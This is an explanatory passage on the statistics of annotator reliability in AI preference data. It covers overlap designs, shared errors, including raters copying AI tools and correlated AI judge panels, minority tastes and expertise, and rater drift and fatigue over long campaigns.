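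What agreement reveals about skill also depends on which raters judge the same comparisons. Suppose a project sends every comparison to one junior and one senior rater, and each pair agrees 58% of the time. If raters make errors independently, everyone might have an accuracy of 0.7, since the chance that both are right or both are wrong is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. But the seniors could also be at 0.9 and the juniors at 0.6, or the other way round, since 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 is also 0.58. Collecting more votes in the same way would not show which is true, because no two juniors and no two seniors ever judge the same comparison.

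Ma and colleagues proved the general rule. In a graph that links any two raters who share items, the sizes of the skills are recoverable if every connected group contains a loop with an odd number of raters. The shortest such loop is three raters who all overlap, and a ring of five also works. The junior–senior design has only even loops. If the pool splits into groups that share no items, each group needs its own odd loop and its own assumption about chance.

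Patchy overlap also distorts simpler scores. Swanson, Lukin and colleagues (2017) warn in *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* that averaging agreement makes a reliable rater look unreliable if they happen to share items with several unreliable ones. For example, a rater with an accuracy of 0.9 who works with two equally good colleagues and three guessers agrees with them 63% of the time on average. A rater with an accuracy of 0.7 who works with five people at 0.9 agrees with them 66% of the time, and so looks better. The three-rater formula avoids this mistake because it accounts for the partners' skill.

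### How many shared items it takes

The formula is exact only if the agreement rates are exact. A rescaled rate c estimated from n shared items has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of √((1 − c²) / n). In the example above, c_23 is 0.08, so with 400 shared items its standard error is 0.05, more than half its value.

That error matters because the formula divides by c_23. If c_23 is one standard error too high, at 0.13, rater 1's estimated accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.81. If it is one standard error too low, at 0.03, the estimate rises to 1.15, which is impossible. About one time in twenty, c_23 is negative and the formula usually has no solution. The best rater's estimated accuracy is unreliable here because the other two raters are weak.

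Reducing the standard error of c_23 to 0.02 would take about 2,500 shared items. Three raters with accuracies of 0.8 would need far fewer, because 400 shared items give a standard error of about 0.03 for each estimated accuracy.

Bonald and Combes found that halving the rescaled skill of the best reference raters multiplies the required number of items by roughly 16. Halving the share of items that each rater judges multiplies it by four, since two raters then have a quarter as many items in common. They also proved that no other method can avoid this growth.

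Large feedback projects have many votes but little overlap between any two people. In HelpSteer3-Preference, even with five votes on each comparison, the average rater would have cast only about 32, and most pairs of raters would have no comparison in common. Estimation therefore has to combine evidence from many pairs. Ma and colleagues choose the skills that minimise

Σ n_ij (c_ij − s_i s_j)²

where n_ij is the number of items that raters i and j share, so pairs with little overlap count for little. EM also combines evidence across the pool, since it uses every vote.

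On real data, the gains over a simple majority vote are uneven. Bonald and Combes compared methods on six public datasets with known answers, after reducing every task to two options. They dropped raters with fewer than ten votes because otherwise no method consistently matched the majority vote.

| Dataset | Average votes per rater | Majority vote, share wrong | EM, share wrong | Triangular Estimation, share wrong |
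|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 88 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Bird | 108 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Duchenne | 19 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Dog | 74 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Temp | 61 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| RTE | 49 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.38 |

Triangular Estimation did best on the two datasets with the most votes per rater. On RTE, in which raters judge whether one sentence follows from another, it was wrong almost four times as often as majority vote. This may be partly because it gives each rater a single accuracy. In Paun and colleagues' comparison, models with full confusion matrices beat majority vote on a task of this kind.

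### Errors that raters share

Sparse data make skill estimates noisy, but more votes reduce the noise. Shared errors bias the estimates, and collecting more votes from the same people makes the estimates look more precise without correcting the bias.

Raters can make the same errors without any contact. Several may use the same shortcut, such as choosing the longer response when they are unsure. A fluent answer with a wrong date will fool every rater who doesn't check the date. Raters may also ask the same AI tool. Cox reported that some of OpenAI's contractors lost their jobs for using AI in this work.

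A shared tool can change the agreement rates used in the three-rater formula even when it doesn't change anyone's accuracy. Suppose three raters each have an accuracy of 0.7. Raters 1 and 2 copy the same tool on the same half of the comparisons, and the tool is also right 70% of the time, so copying doesn't change their accuracy. They always agree on the copied half and agree 58% of the time on the rest, or 79% overall. Rater 3 works alone and agrees with each of them 58% of the time. The rescaled agreement rate is 0.58 for raters 1 and 2, and 0.16 for each pair that includes rater 3.

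| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters 1 and 2, who share a tool | 0.70 | 0.88 | 2.00 |
| Rater 3, who works alone | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.43 |

The honest rater's estimated skill falls because the formula treats the copiers' extra agreement as a sign of skill. If the two copiers vote for A and rater 3 votes for B, the model gives A a 97% chance of being better. The correct figure is 57%, since the copiers' two votes often reflect only one opinion.

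With a fourth rater who also works alone and is right 70% of the time, the formula returns the correct accuracy for rater 1 if raters 3 and 4 are the reference pair. But Triangular Estimation uses the pair that agrees most, which for the honest raters is the two copiers. With equal overlap between all pairs, Ma and colleagues' least-squares method would still estimate the copiers' accuracy at about 0.88 and the honest raters' at about 0.62. If most of the pool used the tool, the model's latent answer would move towards the tool's answer, and raters who worked alone would score badly whenever they corrected the tool.

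Medical statisticians face this problem when they use the same models to estimate the accuracy of diagnostic tests and no test is perfect. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated 504,000 datasets with four tests, two of which had correlated errors among patients with the disease. A model that assumed independence typically overestimated those two tests' chances of detecting the disease. The median error was 0.094, and in a few settings it was about 0.4.

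They also tried the standard check, which compares the correlation between each pair of tests with the correlation that the fitted model predicts. It flagged a problem in 74% of the fitted models, but it identified the correct pair only 12% of the time and pointed to the other two tests 65% of the time. The example with four raters suggests why. The least-squares fit overestimates the copiers' skill to explain their agreement, so it predicts almost exactly how often they agree. It also underestimates the honest raters' skill, so it predicts that they agree 53% of the time when they actually agree 58% of the time. That gap wrongly casts suspicion on the honest raters.

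Panels of AI judges provide a severe real case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven model families label 1,000 pairs of sentences for which 100 people had already voted, and counted the people's majority as correct. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of the items; if they had erred independently, this should have happened less than once. The Dawid-Skene model was right on 70.7% of items, and a simple majority on 72.0%. On three other datasets the model ranged from 0.1 points worse than the majority to 0.8 points better.

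People share some errors, though fewer than these models do. Kohli estimated that ten human votes on such items were equivalent to between four and six independent ones. The estimate is rough because Kohli drew votes from each item's total without following individual people. It therefore reflects items that divide or mislead many people, but would miss any effect of raters copying one another.

Using different tools may not make raters much more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on 400 preference pairs. The models were correct about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. The errors of five weaker open models on the same pairs had a correlation of 0.20.

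### Remedies for shared errors

One remedy is to add the dependence between errors to the model. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* describes the two most common ways to do this. A fixed-effect model has an extra term for each pair of tests that may err together. A latent trait model adds an unobserved property of the patient, such as the severity of the disease, that affects several tests. For human feedback, this property could be how misleading a comparison is.

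The data may not contain enough information for either. With three raters, the two-coin model already uses all seven free numbers in the data, so adding even one term leaves it without a unique solution. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, faced this problem with veterinary tests and devised an iterative algorithm to limit the number of unknowns. A fourth rater allows extra terms, but choosing them requires knowing which raters err together. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, note that researchers often can't tell whether there is any dependence, and Okkaoglu and colleagues' results show that the usual checks are unreliable.

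Another remedy is to collect some trusted answers and see which judges make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues used this information to decide which majority decisions to keep. One of their rules ranks each decision by how many judges support it from outside a group known to fail together. When they changed the reference labels to simulate such a failure, the rule raised accuracy among the kept decisions by 2 to 5 percentage points. Without such a failure, it did slightly worse than keeping the decisions with the largest majorities. Their conditions for using the special rules included an improvement over a plain majority, and none of the 11 factuality and coding tasks they then screened met all the conditions.

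The overall level of correlation did not reveal the problem either. As the simulated failure spread, the measured correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The ten judges therefore appeared to go from being worth 3.4 independent judges to 6.0, even as their majority decisions became less reliable.

Even knowing the correlations exactly would not recover the missing information. Kohli used the known answers to calculate weights that favoured judges with less correlated errors. These weights helped on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another. Finding out that raters share a tool and stopping them, or at least keeping those raters off the same comparisons, is probably more useful than correcting for the shared tool afterwards.

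### Taste, expertise and error

Raters can also agree because they have the same taste. Suppose 60% of a pool prefers brief answers and 40% prefers thorough ones, each comparison offers one of each, and every rater votes for the kind they prefer 90% of the time. Two raters with the same taste then agree 82% of the time and two with different tastes agree 18% of the time, so the rescaled rates are 0.64 and −0.64.

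The one-coin model fits these rates perfectly by giving the majority an accuracy of 0.9 and the minority, who are 40% of the pool, an accuracy of 0.1. The minority's log-odds weight is −2.20, so the model counts each of their votes for a thorough answer as strong evidence for the brief one.

Suppose, more realistically, that only half the comparisons depend on length and the other half depend on factual accuracy, where everyone is right 90% of the time. Measured against the majority's answers, the minority is right on 90% of the factual comparisons and 10% of the length comparisons, or 50% overall, so their votes get a weight of zero. The project loses both their preference for thorough answers and their votes on facts, which were as good as anyone's.

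In this second case, members of the minority still agree with one another 82% of the time, whereas people who guess would agree half the time. The three-rater formula gives an accuracy of 0.9 for three of them, just as it does for three members of the majority. Both estimates are correct, but they measure accuracy against different answers, which a model with one latent answer per item cannot represent.

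Whether the minority is wrong depends on the project's goals. If the guidelines require brevity, voting for length is a mistake, even if it is sincere. But the model doesn't use the guidelines, so the same votes would produce the same scores if the guidelines required thorough answers. It scores raters against the preferences of the larger or more consistent group. If the whole pool changed its standard together, the agreement rates might not change at all.

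*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) describes two ways researchers have handled such disagreement. Methods like Dawid-Skene and MACE estimate one correct label for each item and count departures from it as errors. A newer approach, learning from disagreement, keeps all the votes and trains a model to predict their distribution or each rater's vote separately. Its supporters point to subjective tasks on which disagreement follows raters' backgrounds. One study cited in *NUTMEG* found that conservative raters were less likely to judge anti-Black language toxic, a pattern a single label would hide. The drawback of keeping every vote is that the model also learns from careless and random ones.

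NUTMEG tries to keep the disagreement between groups and remove the mistakes within them. It extends MACE by giving each item a separate latent answer for each group of raters. For rater j in group k, the probability of voting l on item i is

P(vote = l) = θ_j × [1 if l is group k's answer to item i, otherwise 0] + (1 − θ_j) × ξ_j(l)

Here θ_j is how often the rater deliberately gives the group's answer, and ξ_j describes how the rater guesses the rest of the time. If three majority raters vote for the brief answer and two minority raters vote for the thorough one, NUTMEG can treat all five votes as correct for their groups. A minority rater who keeps contradicting other members of the minority would still get a lower θ_j.

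Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 150 raters, 20% of them in a minority group, and five votes on each of 500 items. They varied how often the groups disagreed and how often raters voted at random. As the groups disagreed more often, majority voting, Dawid-Skene, MACE and two other standard models stayed accurate about the majority's answers but recovered fewer of the minority's. NUTMEG recovered most of both. Its estimates of raters' competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with their true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

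The simulated raters behaved exactly as NUTMEG assumes, so this test favoured it. NUTMEG needs enough votes from each group. With five votes per item and a minority of 20%, about a third of items would get no minority vote. When the minority made up 30% of raters, five votes per item were enough to recover 92% of its answers, but a minority of 10% would have needed more than 15. When the groups rarely disagreed, NUTMEG overestimated how often they did.

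The results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues used a dataset in which people of known age, gender, race and education had rated how polite or offensive texts were. For politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted the judgements of new raters in each group better than models trained on majority labels, MACE labels or all the raw votes. For offensiveness, the difference was not significant, probably because opinions did not divide by demographic group.

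A preference for brevity may not follow demographic lines either. A feedback project would then have to infer the groups from the votes, which Ivey and colleagues suggest but did not test. It would also have to limit the number of groups, because if every rater could form a separate group, every vote would match its group's answer and none would count as a mistake.

Raters also make mistakes. Swanson and colleagues asked whether low agreement about sarcasm reflected real ambiguity or unreliable workers, and collected 25 votes each on posts that had originally received five to seven. All 25 raters agreed that one post was sarcastic, though only two of the original five had called it that, which suggests that the other three had missed something. Another post, which none of its original six raters had called sarcastic, split the larger panel almost evenly. This suggests that a small panel can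 be unanimous about a post on which people really are divided. More elaborate ways of scoring the raters, including Dawid-Skene, gave no clear improvement over majority vote.

A minority can also disagree because it knows more. Li, Fahlström Myrman and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks*, point out that a single overall score can make a specialist look unreliable. Suppose a programmer is right on 95% of comparisons about code and 55% of the others, and code makes up a fifth of the work. The programmer's overall accuracy is 0.63, which gives every vote a weight of 0.53, although votes about code should have a weight of 2.94. Li and colleagues instead train a neural network to predict, from an item's text, how likely each rater is to be right about it. This model is hard to train from scratch, so they start with labels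 produced by a simpler method, such as majority voting. If most raters miss the same bugs, those labels will be wrong, and the programmer's correct votes will look like errors.

A small group whose members agree with one another but not with the rest may share a taste, an area of expertise or an AI tool. Agreement rates alone can look the same in all three cases, but the right response differs. A shared taste calls for keeping a separate answer for the group, shared expertise for giving its votes more weight, and a shared tool for discounting them. Some projects collect a written reason with each vote, which can help distinguish these cases. For example, a note that identifies the bug in a program is stronger evidence of expertise than the vote alone.

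## How much raters change over a long campaign

The estimates in the previous two sections assume that a rater who is right 80% of the time in January is still right 80% of the time in June. For simple questions about photographs, this is roughly true of most raters who stay on the job. When a task calls for more judgement, raters change many of their answers within weeks, and it is often unclear whether they have improved.

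### Months of simple work

In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2017) analysed about nine million annotations from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. In one job, which lasted nine months, 2,674 people wrote short descriptions of parts of images. In two others, which lasted three months each, 2,179 people wrote questions and answers about images, and 3,913 people voted on whether those questions and answers were correct. The researchers concentrated on people who had completed at least 100 tasks, which took five to seven hours. In the nine-month job, half of these people worked for more than 23 hours.

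| Job | People with at least 100 tasks | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Average change per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% | 3.3 points |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% | 3.1 points |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% | 3.1 points |

The last column ignores direction, so one rater's gain can't cancel another's loss. Changes of about three points are small, and some of that must be luck. A rater whose accuracy stays at 88% will still do better on some batches than on others. With 140 question-answer pairs at the start and another 140 at the end, luck alone would produce an average difference of 3.1 points in either direction.

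Among people who wrote questions for at least 200 tasks, average accuracy on the first five tasks also predicted accuracy on the final tenth of their tasks, with an average error of 3.4 points, compared with 6.9 points from guessing that everyone would perform at the pool's average. A model that used 200 tasks of history and allowed for a short learning period reduced the error to 1.4 points, although for people who did little more than 200 tasks, this history overlaps with the final tenth.

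Hata and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays this steady because people work out how much quality they need to get paid and deliver exactly that. They had 1,134 people check image descriptions, with gold questions mixed in. Some had to get 96% of their recent gold questions right and others only 70%, and some in each group could see their score and the threshold. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four conditions, but the conditions differed in how long people stayed. Of the 267 people who could see that they needed 96%, 200 stopped working once their score fell below it.

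The long-term figures cover only people who did at least 100 tasks, so they look better than figures for the whole pool would. These people made up about a quarter of the workers who described images and about 5% of those who checked questions and answers. Many weaker workers had probably left before reaching 100 tasks. Workers could also stop whenever they felt tired or bored, which is harder for a contractor with fixed hours or a daily quota.

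Accuracy in this study means approval by other workers. In the two writing jobs, it was the share of a person's submissions that a majority of three checkers accepted. In the checking job, it was how often a person voted with the majority, which understates change because the person's own vote was one of the three. If the other two checkers are each right 90% of the time, someone whose true accuracy falls from 90% to 70% would vote with the majority 91% of the time at first and 75% later, a drop of 16 points instead of 20.

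If the whole crowd had drifted together, everyone would have appeared stable. To check, Hata and colleagues sent 15,000 items to new workers six months after the original collection, and the new majority agreed with the old one on 99.3% of them. Many of those matches would have happened by chance because most submissions were fine. If majorities accept 92% of items, two unrelated verdicts will match 85% of the time. Still, 99.3% is good evidence that the crowd's idea of a true statement about a picture did not change. The researchers' own verdicts on another 1,000 items matched the majority 98.2% of the time.

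The tasks, however, made stability unusually likely. In one, workers decided whether "the zebras have stripes" correctly described part of an image. People have far less room to change their standard for that than for whether a reply is tactful.

### The few who change a lot

Even when the average change is only three points, some people may change much more. For image descriptions, the absolute change averaged 3.3 points, with a standard deviation of 5.6. Since an absolute change can't be negative, a standard deviation this far above the average means that most people changed very little and a few changed a great deal. The figures would fit a pool in which nine people out of ten changed by 1.5 points and the tenth by 20.

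Accuracy can also stay high while effort falls. Some people gradually began reusing sentences that would be true of almost any image, and checkers still accepted these as correct. Hata and colleagues used the variety of people's wording to estimate that this group included about 7% of those describing images and 2% of those writing questions. A rater who compares AI responses could similarly save effort by always choosing the longer one, and would still be right whenever the longer one was better.

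Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, reanalysed the CIFAR-10H dataset to look for sharp falls in accuracy within a single session. In CIFAR-10H, 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as cat, ship and truck. Their accuracy, measured against known labels rather than the majority's answers, averaged 94.9%. For 18 workers, it fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first 100 photographs and the last 100. Nine of those 18 still passed the check that required 75% correct answers on ten gold questions.

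Those 18 people are 0.7% of the pool. If everyone had the average accuracy, luck would produce one or two falls of that size. Less accurate people's scores fluctuate more, and about one in fifty raters with a steady accuracy of 85% would show such a fall, so luck may account for several of the 18.

The difficulty of the photographs can't explain the most dramatic changes, because other people stayed accurate on the same ones. One person was nearly perfect for about 120 photographs and then deteriorated sharply. Another person's accuracy dropped to about 15% for a short stretch in the middle of the session and then recovered completely, and that person still got nine of the ten gold questions right.

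More people may have changed than were counted. Mou and colleagues counted only falls, so they left out anyone who improved by 10 points. Comparing two halves can also miss a short lapse. The person who dropped to 15% did so between roughly the 100th and the 120th photograph, so the errors lowered the second half's score. If the lapse had begun ten photographs earlier, the errors would have been split between the halves, and the two scores would have been almost the same.

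Accuracy can also change gradually, in either direction. In *Predicting Next Label Quality*, Jung, Park and Lease (2014) studied 63 people who judged whether web pages were relevant to search queries. Each had judged at least 20 pages with known answers, and 163 on average. Of the two people whose records they plot, one made errors more and more often and the other less and less often. They used such records to build a time-series model that predicts whether a person's next label will be right.

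They also use two invented workers, each right on five of ten items, to explain why a single accuracy figure is not enough. Alice alternates between right and wrong answers, while Bob gets the first four wrong and the last four right. Bob's next answer is much more likely to be right than Alice's.

Two plotted records are too few to show how common such trends are, and a trend can appear by chance. If a rater with a steady accuracy of 70% makes 163 judgements, their accuracy in the first and second halves will differ by more than 14 points about one time in twenty. Among 63 such raters, about three would therefore seem to have changed substantially even though none had.

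The number of raters who change is a poor guide to how many votes are affected, because some raters do far more of the work than others. In the jobs that Hata and colleagues studied, the busiest fifth of workers completed around 90% of the tasks. Among workers who described images, the busiest 1%, about 27 people, averaged 5,455 tasks each and did almost a quarter of the job. If one of them had become careless halfway through, that person would have done as much damage as 24 average workers doing the same.

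### Tired by the afternoon

Much of the evidence on fatigue comes from medicine, where people do demanding visual work for long hours. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms at workshops. Specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

An analysis of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists compared each draft with the final version after senior staff had reviewed it. The drafts generally resembled the final versions less as the day went on. Similarity rose somewhat around midday, which suggests that a lunch break helped, but this recovery was weaker towards the end of the week. Similarity is a rough measure, because a reviewer may rewrite a sentence without changing the diagnosis.

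A rater's accuracy can vary widely within each day and still be stable over months. Suppose a rater is right 95% of the time every morning and 85% of the time every afternoon. If half of the rater's votes each month come from mornings and half from afternoons, monthly accuracy will stay at 90%, with no change between the first month and the last. The project would still do better to give the morning votes more weight.

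Hata and colleagues suggest that their workers avoided fatigue by taking breaks or leaving when they felt tired. This strategy may not always work. In earlier research they cite, people misjudged how much rest they needed after continuous work, recovered only partly and performed worse after the break.

### Learning, or agreeing on a standard

In Hata and colleagues' study, workers got faster with practice. Those who checked questions and answers went from 4.5 seconds per item to under 3.4, while their accuracy barely changed.

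Raters have more room to improve on harder tasks, but these tasks often lack known answers, so researchers have to look for signs of improvement in how much raters agree with one another. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* reports an example.

For a 2023 study, researchers recruited people who knew Myanmar's politics well but were not necessarily experts on hate speech. Each person labelled 100 posts a day for four days, and a partner initially labelled the same posts. Average agreement rose from 68.75% to 93% by the fourth round.

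The raters may have learned to recognise hate speech, or partners may have settled on the same standard, whether or not it was correct. Agreement would also rise if later batches happened to contain fewer hateful posts, even if nobody had learned anything. If only one post in a batch of 100 is hateful and one partner misses it, the two still agree on the other 99.

Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, had 25 raters label some texts twice. The texts were AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager, and the raters marked which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, the person used. Ten raters were psychologists or communication experts, and the other fifteen were teachers, parents and adolescents. Each rater labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 174 others over the next two weeks, and the original 30 again in the last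 week.

On average, raters kept only about 65% of the original technique labels. Labels for concrete techniques were the most stable, and raters kept 74.5% of those for flattery. They kept only 40.8% of the labels for "liking", a vaguer category, and often replaced it with a more specific one. The total number of labels hardly changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, so tracking only the total would not have revealed these changes.

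Some of the other 35% is ordinary inconsistency, since the same raters would have changed some labels even if they had repeated the task the next day. Without a next-day repeat for comparison, we can't tell how much of the change is drift over the four weeks of work.

The evidence that the later labels were better is modest. Markiewicz and colleagues had no answer key, so they taught language models the task with early labels and with later ones, then compared the results. They scored each model by how much its list of techniques overlapped with the raters' majority list, where 1 is a perfect match. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.521 with 30 labelled examples from the first week and 0.536 with 30 from the last. A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.268 after training on the early labels and 0.275 after training on the later ones.

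Even this small gain could reflect a change in the raters' standard rather than an improvement in their accuracy. The same raters produced the test labels during the middle two weeks. Between the first week and that period, the researchers held a session to answer questions and clear up misunderstandings. If the session changed the raters' standard, the later labels would match the test labels better than the early labels do, because only the early labels were produced before it.

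Experts showed more signs of improvement than non-experts. Agreement among experts rose from 0.383 to 0.405, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while agreement among non-experts went from 0.290 to 0.286. When asked what might happen to the teenager who gave in, experts listed an average of 2.28 consequences per text in the first week and 3.27 in the last, while non-experts listed 2.45 and 2.51. This may mean experience helps most when people already have the concepts to make sense of it, but ten experts are too few to be sure.

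All groups became more confident, whether or not their labels improved much. The raters also worked faster, taking 5.9 minutes per text instead of 6.6, but reported more effort and frustration. Learning and fatigue probably happened at the same time, and a single accuracy figure would have shown only their combined effect.

### Repeated questions of taste

In some tasks, the only right answer is the rater's own reaction. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) studies how often the phrase "rather than" irritates readers of research papers. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 sentences in two batches on different days, without knowing which papers the sentences came from. Each also saw 80 sentences a second time without being told. One gave the repeated sentences the same label 76% of the time, and the other did so 84% of the time.

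Few of the label changes on repeated sentences involved "annoying", and those few showed no clear trend. However, the more consistent rater labeled 5.6% of the sentences from 2026 papers "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The rate was flat within each batch, so the increase seems to have happened between the two days. It could still be due to chance, because a test for a trend across all of this rater's labels fell just short of statistical significance. The repeated sentences cannot show whether the rater changed between batches, because each one reappeared in the same batch as the original.

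The other rater felt increasingly annoyed by the phrase as the work went on. The share of 2026 sentences labelled annoying was 11.5% in the first batch and 11.6% in the second, but 17.9% in a separate set labelled later. Asking raters whether their standards have changed may therefore be useful, but it does not replace measuring the change.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters who compared the same AI responses again repeated 68.0% of their original choices, though this figure comes from only 75 comparisons. They repeated 73.9% of the choices in which they had called one response "much better" and 58.6% of those in which they had called it "slightly better".

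Inconsistency at a constant rate is enough to explain the overall figure. Ignoring ties, if a rater has an 80% chance of choosing their usual side each time they see a comparison, they will choose the same side twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

In PRISM, a dataset in which people score AI responses from 1 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. The average gap was 35 points and the largest was 90. They sorted the cases by probable cause.

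| Probable cause | Cases | Example of one person's scores |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion to report | 25 | 10, 50 and 100 for the same friendly reply to "Hello" |
| An opinion formed on the spot | 14 | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model |
| A misreading or confusion about the task | 4 | 47 and 1 for a response that only repeated the prompt |
| A real but unsettled opinion | 1 | 63 and 85 for agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person |

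Ghafouri and colleagues selected these 44 cases for being inconsistent, so we can't use them to estimate how often people contradict themselves. The paper's 19.9% inconsistency rate for PRISM covers a broader set, including prompts and responses that were similar but not identical.

The causes are also interpretations, which the researchers inferred largely from the content. They reasoned that nobody has a deep view about a greeting, but many people can see a neutral answer as either balanced or evasive. A tired rater could have produced any of these gaps. A change in score need not change a vote. Someone who gives a response 87 one day and 54 the next would prefer it both times to an alternative they always score at 40.

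Even so, the examples point to a problem that more training for raters might not solve. If a person has no settled view about which of two greetings is better, there is no skill for practice to improve or fatigue to reduce. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Philip Converse's 1964 finding in political science that, on several issues, people's answers to the same survey question at different times were only weakly related. Many respondents seemed to have no stable opinion.

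### Preference raters over months

None of these studies follows the same people through months of comparing AI responses. The closest evidence on preferences spans three days, and the longest records are of people judging photographs. Public preference data rarely allow such a study. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the most widely used datasets, the same person seldom judges the same output twice. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, add that the available datasets often have timestamps but don't reliably identify raters, and usually lack records of breaks, workload and time on task.

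Forgetting is especially hard to detect in the existing results. Hata and colleagues lined up each worker's tasks from first to last, so a worker who paused for a month looks the same as one who never stopped. Markiewicz and colleagues' raters worked through a four-week schedule with no long break. That paper cites earlier research on hate speech in which people agreed less with their own past labels over time. Forgetting the guidelines could cause this, but so could forgetting the earlier answer. Someone who sees an item again after an hour may remember what they chose, which makes them look more consistent than they are.

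Some questions in feedback work resemble a check on a photograph, such as whether a response is in the right language. For these, Hata and colleagues' results are a reasonable starting point, and a fixed accuracy may serve well for most raters who stay. Judgements about warmth, tact or style are closer to the tasks in which people replaced a third of their labels or relabelled a fifth of their sentences. People's inconsistency in those tasks is larger than any steady trend that researchers have found, so a project would need many votes from each rater to distinguish a trend from inconsistency.

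Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions, such as long exposure to distressing conversations, could change what many raters prefer in the same direction, which would matter more than individual raters wavering. Raters under strain might, for instance, come to reward intense emotional validation. The paper proposes ways to test this hypothesis but does not measure any such change. Most public evidence about psychological strain comes from content moderation, not from comparisons of AI responses.

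If strain does shift raters' choices in the same direction, collecting more votes would make the bias worse. Suppose raters are evenly split between a warm reply and a measured one at the start of a campaign, and strain later gives each of them a 60% chance of choosing the warm one. A single vote would then favour the warm reply 60% of the time, but a majority of five would favour it 68% of the time.

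## What a fixed-skill model estimates when skill moves

The one-coin model assumes that a rater's accuracy "remains stable over time and across different tasks" (*Streaming Bayesian Inference for Crowdsourced Classification*, 2019). If a rater is right 90% of the time in the first half of a campaign and 60% in the second, the model estimates the average, 75%, only if the other raters' changes are unrelated to this rater's. Otherwise the estimate can be too high or too low, and the estimates for raters who never changed are also wrong.

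### Why the estimate is not the average

Suppose raters overlap evenly, so that each pair shares comparisons at the same rate throughout the campaign. At any moment, two raters' rescaled agreement is the product of their rescaled skills at that moment. Their agreement over the whole campaign is the average of that product, which is

c_ij = mean(s_i) × mean(s_j) + cov(s_i, s_j)

The last term is the covariance of the two skills over time. It is positive when the two raters tend to be good in the same weeks, negative when one tends to be good while the other is poor, and zero when either rater's skill stays constant. A fixed-skill model has only the first term, so it counts positive covariance as skill and negative covariance as a lack of skill.

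Take three raters and two equal halves of a campaign. One rater holds steady at 0.80, a rescaled skill of 0.6. Another falls from 0.9 to 0.6, and the last rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The two who change have rescaled skills of 0.8 and 0.2, in one order or the other, so their product is 0.16 in both halves. The product of their averages would be 0.25, which makes the covariance −0.09. Each agrees with the steady rater at a rescaled rate of 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30. The three-rater formula then gives

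- √(0.16 × 0.30 / 0.30) = 0.40 for each rater who changed, an accuracy of 0.70
- √(0.30 × 0.30 / 0.16) = 0.75 for the steady rater, an accuracy of 0.875

Now suppose both fall from 0.9 to 0.6. Their product is 0.64 in the first half and 0.04 in the second, averaging 0.34, and the covariance is +0.09. Their agreement with the steady rater is still 0.30.

| | True average accuracy | Estimate if one falls and one rises | Estimate if both fall |
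|---|---|---|---|
| Each rater who changes | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Steady rater | 0.80 | 0.875 | 0.76 |

When both fall, the model ranks them above the steady rater, although their average is lower and they are much worse by the end.

The one-coin estimates approach these values as the number of shared comparisons grows, so collecting more votes doesn't correct the error. If A and B are equally likely to be better, the best-fitting one-coin model gives the same numbers as the formula. It also reproduces all three agreement rates exactly, so checking the fit doesn't reveal the mistake.

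The distortion can be worse for a rater whose skill changes in the opposite direction from everyone else's. Suppose a newcomer learns, going from 0.6 to 0.9, while everyone else tires and goes from 0.9 to 0.6. The newcomer then agrees with each colleague at a rescaled rate of 0.16, and the colleagues agree with one another at a rescaled rate of 0.34. The formula estimates the newcomer's skill at 0.64 and the colleagues' at 0.79, even though all of them average 0.75 and the newcomer is the best rater by the end.

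Changes in skill can mislead these models in the same way as other sources of shared error. Two raters who tire together make more mistakes in the same weeks, so their errors are correlated across the campaign even if they are independent within each week. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) therefore replaces the usual independence assumption with a weaker one, which requires votes to be independent only after the model accounts for recorded circumstances. These can include the order of the work and the rater's fatigue. The assumption still fails if something unrecorded affects several raters.

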